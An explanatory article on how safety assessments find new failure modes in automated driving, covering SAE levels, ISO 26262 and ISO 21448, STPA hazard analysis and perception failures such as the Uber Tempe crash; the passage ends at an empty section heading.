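# New failure modes in automated driving and how safety assessments look for them

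## What driving automation takes over, and which of its failures are new

Driving automation is hardware and software that performs part or all of the driving of a road vehicle on a sustained basis. It ranges from systems that keep a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead to taxis with nobody at the wheel. Automation can remove some causes of ordinary crashes, such as drivers who drink, text or fall asleep, but it also brings failures that ordinary cars do not have. A safety assessment has to find those failures before the vehicle reaches the public or, if someone else has already looked for them, judge whether that search was good enough.

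### The driving task and who does it

Driving consists of sensing, predicting, deciding and acting. When a car's motorway lane ends at a row of cones, its cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) have to detect the cones, and its software has to classify them as a lane closure rather than litter. The software then has to predict whether the lorry alongside will leave a gap, decide whether to merge or slow down, and steer or brake accordingly. An error in one step carries into the later ones, so a car whose software misses the cones will not brake for them, even if its brakes work perfectly.

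SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines the usual vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also called J3016. Its "dynamic driving task" includes steering, speed control, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights and horn, but not choosing the destination. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

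J3016 then sorts systems into six levels according to who does what.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
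| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The most important difference for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the human must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the human may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request, the system's signal to resume driving. SAE International calls this readiness to respond "receptivity" and compares it to a person's ability to react to a fire alarm without having watched it. After the request, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4 the people on board are passengers, and nobody needs to respond.

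Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance (SAE International uses that name only for Level 1 and calls the pair "driver support"). Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The level applies to the feature that is running, not to the car, so one car can be at Level 1 on a country road and at Level 3 in a motorway jam. The level also describes the feature's design rather than anyone's behaviour, so a driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 system controls the speed still has the role of driver. An assessor can learn from a Level 2 specification what the human is supposed to do, but not whether people do it.

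"Limited conditions" in the table means the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. A traffic-jam feature might work only in slow motorway traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The row of cones marks the edge of that feature's domain. The boundary is not always this clear. In another of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines gets past a short faded stretch by using its map or following the car ahead, and issues a takeover request only if the lines stay missing for longer.

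In an ordinary car, the driver notices when fog has become too thick to keep driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits, and that recognising it has passed them is harder than stopping safely afterwards. Conditions can change unexpectedly, as when it rains on a day forecast to be sunny. Worse, the vehicle may pass a limit that its designers never identified.

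When a trip cannot continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. A driverless taxi with a failing computer might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the hard shoulder, park and call for help. A Level 4 system must manage this on its own, while a Level 3 system may manage it where the shoulder is free but cannot guarantee it everywhere. Some risk remains even after the vehicle stops. J3016 also allows a stop in the lane of travel, where the car can hold up a fire engine. A May 2026 amendment to the UN's rules, on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one place with fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition, which seems a more modest term.

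### Three sources of danger

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with broken parts and software faults. The first part of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether a component fails at random or a design mistake is present in every copy. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* expressly excludes the nominal performance of those systems, so the standard covers a radar that stops working but not a working radar that isn't good enough for the job.

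ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was written to address that gap. It covers systems that work exactly as built and are still dangerous because of a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. For example, the specification may have no requirement for a worker who waves traffic through the cones, or the camera may be unable to distinguish orange cones from a low orange sun. In the second case, the sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. ISO acknowledges that such insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies.

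In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go of the wheel where they should still be holding it. Under ISO 26262, the engineers gave this unintended activation the lowest rating, "quality management", which adds no special safety requirements. They did so partly because a Level 2 driver remains responsible for control. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature found that injuries could be severe and that drivers could not always control the situation. The remaining risk therefore needed further assessment, and a reviewer who checked only the ISO 26262 rating would have missed this need.

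People are the remaining source of danger. A driver using a Level 2 system may stop paying attention or believe the system is on when it is off (mode confusion), and a remote assistant may give a driverless car bad advice. ISO covers badly designed displays, reasonably foreseeable misuse and remote assistance in ISO 21448 rather than in a separate standard, and excludes deliberate abuse of a feature. It is still useful to assess these cases as a separate source of danger, because a camera test will not reveal whether a tired driver misunderstands the dashboard. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks by hackers.

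### When a failure counts as new

A failure is new if human drivers do not make the same error, do not make it in the same way, or do not make it in thousands of cars at once.

Regulators also compare automated driving with human driving. According to UN News (2026), the UN regulation on automated driving requires performance at least as good as that of a competent human driver. But a good average can hide a new failure, so somebody has to check which failures make up the total. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it despite the lower total.

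The same two authors list many incidents with robotaxis and other automated vehicles, then acknowledge that human drivers make all of these types of mistake too. This is correct, partly because a "type" is so broad. A crash described only as "hit the vehicle in front" will not count as new, whatever caused it. So the definition of a new failure has to include how the mistake came about and how far it spreads, as well as its type.

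Unlike a habit of misjudging gaps, which stays with one driver, a software fault is present in every car that runs the software. In December 2025, for example, the robotaxi company Waymo notified US regulators of a single recall to update 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Three cases show where the definition draws the line.

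Drivers have always had burst tyres, but the way an automated car responds to one may be new. ISO 26262 does not cover the burst itself, because a tyre is not an electronic system. Under J3016, the user of a Level 3 system is expected to feel the car pull to one side and take over, even without a takeover request. A driverless car has no one to take over, and if its software keeps steering against the pull at full speed, it is doing something that hardly any human driver would do.

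Whether a car's failure to detect a pedestrian at night is a new kind of failure depends on the cause. Human drivers also miss pedestrians in the dark, typically because of black clothing, glare or fatigue, so a camera that fails for lack of light is failing in a familiar way. Koopman and Widen describe how software trained on data with too few people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, even though the clothing makes the worker easier for a human driver to see. That kind of failure is new, and every car with the same software has it. The two crashes could look identical in a police report, so an assessor needs to know why a car missed pedestrians as well as how often.

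The clearest of the three cases is a car that stops abruptly for a picture of a person, such as a life-size advertisement on the back of a bus. Attentive human drivers do not do this. Nothing in the car has broken, and the software's label, "person", is partly right because the picture does show one. The car may be hit from behind, and Koopman and Widen count the extra crash risk from such "phantom" braking among the burdens a car can place on other road users even when it avoids hitting anything itself. J3016 describes a milder case, in which a Level 4 vehicle stops for an empty bag until a remote assistant clears it to proceed. This is less clearly a new failure, since people brake for bags too.

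### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: whether the developers know of them, and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas. Area 1 is known and safe, area 2 known and unsafe, area 3 unknown and unsafe, area 4 unknown and safe. (*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the words "safe" and "unsafe"; the standard itself has "hazardous" and "not hazardous".)

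For a Level 3 motorway system, an upright row of cones in daylight might belong in area 1. Cones in front of a low sun belong in area 2 if the team has seen the camera fail to recognise them. Area 3 contains the lane closures that the system would fail to handle but that nobody has identified yet, and area 4 contains those that nobody has thought of but the car would handle. Nobody can give a current example from area 3, because identifying one moves it to area 2.

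Most of the work is moving scenarios from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), and then to area 1 (known and not hazardous). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) traces this route for a single scenario. A simulated layout makes the navigation software break its safety limits, which reveals a scenario from area 3. Engineers record it, which moves it to area 2, and then develop a remedy that moves it to area 1. A team that searches well will therefore see its list of known hazards grow before the car gets any safer, so a short list does not by itself show that the car is safe.

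In these terms, an assessment aims to reduce the risk in area 2 to an acceptable level and to show that the vehicle is unlikely enough to meet anything in area 3. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly but have to rely on statistical testing for unknown ones. The resulting argument that the remaining risk is low enough, together with its evidence, forms part of the safety case.

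The size of area 3 is hard to measure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. Koopman and Widen suspect that hazards on real roads have a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of different hazards, each extremely rare. If they are right, no practical amount of testing before release would encounter enough of them. ISO 21448 does allow for learning from cars already on the road, but it still presumes that the risk is acceptable on the first day of deployment.

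A failure is unknown if the developers have not yet found it, and new if human drivers do not fail that way. Stopping for a poster, for example, is new but now known. Still, new failures are probably over-represented in area 3, because records of human crashes contain few hints of them.

The new failures fall into six families. In a perception failure, the car does not detect an object or misclassifies it. In a decision failure, the software recognises the scene correctly but chooses a dangerous action. Mode confusion occurs when the user is mistaken about what state the system is in. A handover failure occurs when control returns to a driver too late, without warning, or when the driver cannot use it. Remote assistance fails when a remote operator gives a driverless vehicle wrong advice, late advice or none. In a fleet failure, many vehicles fail together because they share the same software,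 map or network.

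## Hazard analysis: listing the unsafe actions before anything is tested

The six families are too broad to test directly, so hazard analysis breaks each one down into specific unsafe actions. For example, one decision failure is a car moving into the next lane while a lorry is there, and an engineer can build a test for that. Analysts do hazard analysis on paper, from a description of the system, often before a prototype exists.

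### Describing the system and the people around it

Analysts begin by writing down what the vehicle must do, where it must do it and who else is involved. The running example is a Level 3 system for divided motorways with clear lane markings. It drives at up to 130 km/h, stays in its lane and changes lanes to overtake. Roadworks are outside its operational design domain, so when cones close its lane, the system has to detect them early, send a takeover request and keep driving safely until the driver responds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to stop the car.

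Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analysed a similar "highway chauffeur" for the US Department of Transportation in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. They point out that a system description under ISO 26262 can leave the choice of sensors open, but an ISO 21448 analysis has to specify them. Cameras and radars have different weaknesses, so analysts need to know which sensors the system uses before they can list those weaknesses.

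The list of people should go well beyond the driver. Workers put out the cones and may wave traffic through. Drivers in the next lane decide whether to leave a gap. A map supplier may not know about the closure, and the manufacturer's engineers can use a software update to change how the car behaves.

### Rating the risk under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment. The analyst lists the ways a fault could make the vehicle malfunction, pairs each with a driving situation, and gives every pair three ratings.

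| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain |
| Exposure to the situation | E1, very low probability | E4, high probability |
| Controllability by the people involved | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

Suppose a software fault stops the car from braking as it nears the cones, and people are working behind them. A worker could die, so the severity is S3. Drivers meet lane closures fairly regularly but not on every trip, so E3 is a reasonable exposure rating. The user of a Level 3 system may be reading, so controllability is C3. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of C. The levels run from A to D, with D having the strictest requirements, and "quality management" is below A.

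Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce the full table of combinations, which amounts to adding the three ratings. As long as every class is at least 1, a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives quality management. The cones score 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C. Changing any rating by one step can therefore move the result by a level. An analyst who thought lane closures were rare (E2) would arrive at ASIL B, and so would one who expected most drivers to step in (C2).

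Each pair that receives an ASIL needs a safety goal, such as "the car must not enter a closed lane", assigned the same ASIL. The rest of the development process depends on these goals, so a missing goal is a more serious error than a slightly wrong rating.

### Why these ratings suit automated driving badly

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that this procedure was fine for brakes and airbags but fails when the system makes the driving decisions. One problem is the number of situations. A human driver uses a braking system in a limited number of ways, which analysts can list. An automated driving system has to deal with whatever the road contains, so unless its operational design domain is tiny, the list is practically endless and nobody can argue convincingly that it is complete.

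A deeper problem with the exposure rating is that the system's own decisions change how often it meets a situation. A car that receives roadworks notices and changes lane two kilometres early will hardly ever reach the cones at speed, while one that overtakes until the last moment will do so all the time. An analyst who takes E3 from statistics on human drivers is rating how often humans meet the situation, not how often the automated car will. If the analyst instead assumes that the car will drive cautiously, the rating relies on behaviour that the safety work is supposed to establish.

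Whether a fault is hazardous also depends on how the automated driving system responds to it. Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard for a human driver, who expects the car to brake harder, but a system that detects that its brakes are weak can slow down and leave a longer gap. Finally, an exposure rating applies everywhere and all year round, even though snow is seasonal and pedestrians run across some streets far more often than others.

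Their alternative starts from outcomes. The developer sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from damaged bodywork to deaths, and then divides all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Each incident type becomes a safety goal. The total for every class *j* has to stay within its budget:

$$\sum_k f_{j,k} < F_j$$

Here $f_{j,k}$ is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequences of class *j*, and $F_j$ is the budget for that class.

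In an invented example, the budget allows fewer than 10 severe injuries per billion hours of driving. Hitting a road worker contributes 2, hitting another vehicle while merging contributes 5, and being struck from behind after stopping at the cones contributes 2. The total of 9 is within the budget. If the designers then make the car brake more readily at anything resembling a cone, the figure for hitting road workers might fall to 1 while the figure for being struck from behind rises to 4. The total would then be 10, and the car would no longer meet its limit, although it would be safer for road workers. The ordinary ratings would not show this trade-off because they treat each hazardous event separately.

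The approach has the advantage of making the list of goals complete by definition, but it does not reveal what might cause an incident. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers will still need to analyse scenarios and failures to meet the goals. They also leave open what the budgets should be, which they regard as partly a political question.

### STPA, from losses to unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding those causes. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the usual guide. STPA assumes that accidents come from inadequate control, and that a broken part is only one possible cause of inadequate control.

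The work has four steps. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, which in the example are death or injury and damage to property. They then name the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Two will do here:

- **H1:** the car enters the closed part of the road.
- **H2:** the car comes too close to another vehicle.

H1 is a hazard even when the closed lane is empty and nobody is hurt, because the designers control where the car goes but not where the workers stand. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the car must not enter the closed part of the road".

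The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the control structure. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The driver can switch the system on or off and override it with the wheel and pedals. The system commands the steering and brakes and receives information from the cameras and radar. Higher up, the manufacturer sends software and maps to the car and receives data from it. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the situation, which may be wrong. For example, the system may represent a closed lane as open, or the driver may believe the car has detected the cones when it has not.

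The takeover request is hard to place in this diagram. Becker and colleagues treat it as a command from the system to the driver, but it could equally be feedback to a driver who has authority over the system. According to the *STPA Handbook*, confusing commands with feedback usually does little harm. Analysts who draw the request as feedback will not look for a late request in the third step, but they should find it in the fourth, when they ask how feedback could be late.

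In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. The four possibilities form the columns of this table.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System sends a takeover request | No request while the lane ahead is closed (H1) | Request while the car is halfway through a lane change (H2) | Request with too little time left for the driver to respond before the cones (H1) | Request ends before the driver has taken over (H1) |
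| System changes lane | No lane change while the lane is ending and the next one is free (H1) | Lane change while a lorry is alongside (H2) | Lane change starts once the gap is already closing (H2) | Steering stops with the car between two lanes (H1, H2) |
| System brakes | No braking while the lane is closed and the driver has not responded (H1) | Hard braking while the lane is open and a vehicle follows closely (H2) | Braking starts too late to stop before the cones (H1) | Brakes release before the car has stopped (H1) |
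| Driver steers or brakes | No input after the system has handed over (H1) | Driver brakes during an automated lane change (H2) | Driver steers before checking the next lane (H2) | Driver lets go of the wheel before the system is back in control (H1, H2) |

Every entry describes the real situation in which the action is unsafe. It would be a mistake to write "The system sends no request because it has classified the lane as open", since this mixes the action with one of its causes and may stop the analysts from looking for others. For the late takeover request, the analysts also have to define "late" with a number before anyone can test it. At 130 km/h the car covers 36 metres a second, so a request sent 200 metres before the cones leaves the driver about five and a half seconds. Tests with real drivers are needed to determine whether that is enough.

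The *STPA Handbook* says to keep an unsafe action on the list even when there is a safeguard against it. For example, "the system fails to brake" stays on the list even if the car has separate emergency braking. The handbook's reasons are that the safeguard may fail too, and that nobody would deliberately design a system to fail to brake just because a backup exists.

The same book calls the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that no fifth type exists. An analyst can still overlook a circumstance that makes an action unsafe, such as the lorry alongside. Becker and colleagues dealt with this by listing the relevant circumstances systematically, although such a list contains only what somebody thought to include. For the takeover request they used three states of the driver (attentive, not attentive, unknown) and three positions relative to the operational design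 domain (well inside, approaching the limit, at the limit). They also split the four types into six guide words, which gave 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations for a single command. They then merged these with a standard algorithm for simplifying logical statements.

### From an unsafe action to its triggering condition

In the fourth step of STPA, analysts work out how each unsafe control action could come about and how a correct command could fail to have its effect. The system might send its takeover request late because the map is out of date, or send it on time to a driver who has fallen asleep. Becker and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which the system detects that conditions are getting worse but waits because it predicts they will improve. By the time it stops waiting, too little time remains for the handover.

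These explanations are called loss scenarios, and analysts have traditionally written them as free text. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a fixed structure for them, like the one unsafe control actions already have. The structure is meant partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers see where a scenario is missing.

In an ISO 21448 analysis, each explanation that does not involve a fault must include a functional insufficiency and the triggering condition that exposes it. According to the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025), a gap in the specification can concern the whole vehicle or a single component. The late takeover request could therefore come from either kind of gap or from a performance limit.

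| Where the insufficiency lies | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle specification | The system has to request a takeover only for roadworks on the map | A crew closes a lane at short notice after a crash | Require a response to unmapped closures |
| Component specification | The camera has to detect cones from only 100 metres away | The car approaches at 130 km/h and has less than three seconds left | Require a longer range or a lower speed |
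| Component performance | The camera should detect cones from 300 metres away but cannot do so in glare | The sun is low behind the cones | Add another sensor, or slow down in glare |

The three cars would behave identically at the cones, but a better camera would not help the first one if its software still ignored closures that were not on the map, so the analysts need to trace the cause before they choose a remedy.

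Analysts can also work in the other direction, from a known weakness to a situation worth testing. Rau, Becker and Brewer, in *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, start with software that can misplace lane lines. They combine this weakness with a motorway where cars may use the hard shoulder in heavy traffic and the shoulder narrows without adequate warning. In the resulting scenario, the car misjudges the width of its lane and drifts into the neighbouring lane. A test still needs exact values for details such as speed and width, but the analysis has already shown why the test is worth running.

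ISO 21448 has a simpler risk test than ISO 26262 and assigns no integrity level. In the version that Becker and colleagues used, an event needs further work if it could injure someone and people could not easily control it. Abbaspour and colleagues join these two conditions with "and" in one place and "or" in another. An event that could kill but that drivers can generally control needs further work only under the "or" version, so a reviewer should check which version a team applied.

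### The highway chauffeur study

The study by Becker and colleagues is useful because it shows a whole analysis rather than a few selected examples. The team described a generic Level 3 system with cameras, radar, satellite positioning and maps. They interviewed industry experts, applied STPA to the system and the driver, and reviewed the known limits of each sensor and algorithm. To prompt ideas about the surroundings, they compiled 210 variables, many of them from the codes that US officials use to record fatal crashes. The list includes cones, roadworks and people directing traffic by hand.

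They arrived at four hazards:

- the car leaves its lane or the road;
- it changes lanes into an occupied space;
- it fails to complete a lane change;
- it interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency steering.

From these they derived five safety goals. They also found 59 triggering events (the earlier name for triggering conditions) involving the limits of the technology, another 22 involving foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures.

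Of the 59 technical events, 35 concern the algorithms and only 16 the camera and radar. One of the algorithm events is software that tracks the cab of a lorry but not the flatbed trailer behind it. A team that thoroughly tested only its sensors would miss most of the list. The label "misuse" is somewhat unfair to drivers, since 12 of the 22 misuse events concern the car's interface. In one, a passenger switches the screen to a media player and the controls for the driving system disappear.

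The crash codes were useful in at least one case. A car that cannot find lane markings may follow the vehicle in front, and the codes for erratic driving led the analysts to ask what happens if that vehicle is swerving. They suggested that the car compare the lead vehicle's path with roadside landmarks.

The study has large limitations, which are stated in the paper. It included no simulations or tests, so nobody knows how often any of the 81 events would occur or whether the 126 countermeasures would work. It covered only steering, at constant speed, so the braking row in the table above would have been outside its scope. The system was generic, and the version of the ISO 21448 process available at the time covered only Levels 1 and 2.

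The risk assessment also screened out none of the study's 20 hazardous events, partly because the team assumed that a Level 3 driver could never take over in time. That is a sensible starting assumption, but a real project with hundreds of events would need another way to decide which to address first.

### How STPA compares with FMEA and HAZOP

Many car companies use two older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts or functions one at a time and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each function.

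In the lane closure example, an FMEA would quickly find that a dead radar leaves the car unable to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. It would be less likely to find the case where the radar works but the software assigns its data to the wrong lorry. HAZOP comes closer to STPA, because combining "slow down" with "late" gives almost the same result as one cell in the table. STPA adds the driver, the map supplier and the feedback between them. A good HAZOP team could think of these too, but the method does not require the team to draw the connections.

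Leveson and Thomas go further, claiming that an STPA can include everything the older methods would find, because chains of failures are just one of the ways in which control breaks down. They developed the method, and their argument rests on its underlying theory. It does not show that a tired team with a deadline will find every broken part by using STPA.

The chauffeur study compared its results with an earlier analysis of a lane-centring system. That analysis had looked for electronic faults under ISO 26262, using a process that combined FMEA with STPA. Both analyses found that the car could leave its lane and that it could interfere with a more important system. The earlier one also found a sudden loss of lane centring, which requires a fault and so falls outside ISO 21448. The unsafe control actions were similar enough for one set to serve both standards. This suggests that a team can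 do the first three steps of STPA once and then sort the causes into faults and insufficiencies. The comparison does not show what FMEA or HAZOP would have missed alone, because the process used the methods together.

For most teams, the practical approach is to keep FMEA for component failures and use STPA for all interactions among components and people.

### Handing some of the work to a machine

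Filling in a grid of commands, circumstances and guide words soon becomes tedious, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (Khatun, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to automate it. In one, a machine-learning model combines hazardous events with HAZOP guide words to produce accident scenarios. Neural networks trained on accident records then estimate severity, exposure and controllability, and a fixed rule turns the three ratings into an ASIL. In the paper's example, a camera misses a lane marking during a lane change, causing a rear-end collision. Both methods are concepts, and the paper reports no trial of either.

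The weak point is probably the controllability rating. Becker and colleagues found that existing crash data could not support this rating, and the data describe cars with human drivers. A network trained on them would learn how well attentive people control ordinary cars, but the rating needs to reflect how well a distracted user controls a Level 3 car in the few seconds after a takeover request. Since a change of one controllability class changes the integrity level by one, a small bias would be enough to turn ASIL C into ASIL B across a whole project.

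A language model that drafts unsafe control actions from a finished control structure may fill in every cell of the table fluently, but if the control structure omits the road worker, the table will have no cells for that person. Analysts would do better to ask the model who is missing before they ask it to fill in the table, and to trace every suggestion back to a hazard themselves.

### How an analysis goes wrong, and how a reviewer can tell

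Leaving an actor out of the control structure is the most damaging mistake, because every later step builds on that structure. If the diagram omits the worker who waves cars past the cones, it has no source of commands that could contradict the lane markings, and the list of unsafe control actions won't include a car ignoring the worker's signal. To find such gaps, a reviewer can list everyone who does something during an ordinary event, such as a lane closure, and ask for an explanation if any of them are missing from the diagram. The *STPA Handbook* adds more formal checks, such as whether every physical process has a controller and whether each controller gets the feedback it needs.

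"The car behaves unsafely near roadworks" is too vague to be a useful hazard, because the analysts still have to decide what "unsafely" means. "Camera failure" is too narrow, since it names one cause and leaves out the others. Leveson and Thomas advise against words like "unsafe" and "unintended" in a hazard, and against lists of more than about seven to ten hazards. A reviewer can test each hazard by asking whether two engineers would agree that it had just happened.

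Analyses also go out of date. If the manufacturer replaces the radar, the old list may describe a weakness the new radar doesn't have, and it omits any new ones. Becker and colleagues recommend repeating the ISO 21448 process when the choice of hardware or software introduces new limits. A reviewer can compare the design version in the analysis with the one in the car, and then follow a few references from end to end.

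This turns up inconsistencies in the chauffeur study itself. Its final list has four hazards, H1 to H4, yet four of the triggering events refer to an "H6" and none refers to H4, the interference with a more important system. The text also discusses a thirteenth problem with the interface, although the table ends at twelve. The study mentions that two hazards were dropped along the way, so the most likely explanation is a renumbering that missed a few references. This is harmless in a published example, but in a real project it could mean that a hazard has no countermeasures because everyone believes they are filed under another number.

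Reviewers can now check an STPA against SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), also called J3307, which sets out the required terms, steps and deliverables. Its companion, J3187, explains how to do the work. The MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) sums up this division as "what" and "how". A company can use J3307 to show a regulator or customer that it has carried out an effective STPA. But a team could produce every required document and still forget the road worker, so the reviewer has to read the documents as well as check that they are all there.

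A hazard analysis can become outdated even when the car and its software stay the same. The analysis of the motorway system, for example, would be out of date if road crews started marking closures with flashing lights instead of cones. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers should record their assumptions and watch for evidence against them. If the evidence shows that they underestimated a risk, they should reopen the analysis, and in severe cases keep the fleet off the road until they have dealt with the problem.

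## Testing whether the vehicle recognises unusual objects and scenes

A hazard analysis can predict that a low sun might hide the cones from the camera, but only a test can show whether it does. Testing usually starts with perception, the part of the system that turns sensor readings into a picture of the road. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that the decision software has to treat this picture as true because it has nothing else to check the picture against.

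### From sensor readings to predicted paths

Suppose the Level 3 car is approaching the closed lane and a worker is standing behind the cones. The software goes through roughly the following steps, perhaps ten times a second, in an order that varies between designs.

1. **Detection.** The software picks out parts of the camera image, and clusters of radar or lidar readings, that seem to belong to an object. A neural network usually gives each candidate a score, and the software drops those below a threshold.
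2. **Fusion.** It decides which camera, radar and lidar detections belong to the same object.
3. **Classification.** It gives the object a label from a fixed list, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or cone. Many systems also have a label for "other".
4. **Tracking.** It matches the object to one from the previous round. A series of matched positions shows how fast the object is moving and in which direction.
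5. **Prediction.** It uses the label and the track to work out where the object will probably go next.

The decision software then plans a route that avoids the predicted paths. The vehicle could fail to account for the worker at any of these steps, and each kind of failure needs a different test. Several companies have had to explain such failures to the US authorities, so there are real cases to learn from.

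### Gates and chains

A neural network learns its labels from examples, so it may have no suitable label for something that rarely appears in them. A chain across a driveway is also physically hard to detect. If a lidar's rows of laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a chain 3 centimetres thick may reflect only a few beams.

Waymo's robotaxis had 16 reported collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, cited seven of them, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or responded to them.

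If the car never detected the chain, engineers need to improve the sensors or the training data, but if it detected the chain and treated it as something harmless, like a hanging branch, better sensors won't help. The filing does not distinguish between these two failures, so blaming all 16 collisions on a missing label would be a guess. An assessor inside the company could settle the question by checking the log of each collision for a detection, the label it was given and the path the car had planned.

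The label "other" is meant for objects that fit no other class. It makes the car safer only if the car drives cautiously around things it cannot identify.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US transport accidents, found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. The car would therefore have passed a test that counted only missed detections.

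The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software made of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
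| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing the road. It relied instead on an assumption attached to the new label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. The software also assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still project a pedestrian's movement if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

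The time lost can be estimated from the system's braking limits. Uber's engineers had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres a second) needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. The software still predicted 2.5 seconds before the impact that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid it within the braking limits, and its design left the emergency to the human operator. She had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

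No sensor or system reported a fault during the trip. In ISO 21448 terms, the problem was a functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition was a person with a bicycle away from a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to take tracking history into account. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the fault in this scene, but weaker evidence that the software would handle a person pushing a wheelchair or carrying a ladder. An assessor should therefore test other objects that are hard to label and check that the software keeps its speed estimate each time the label changes.

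### Correct labels and wrong predictions

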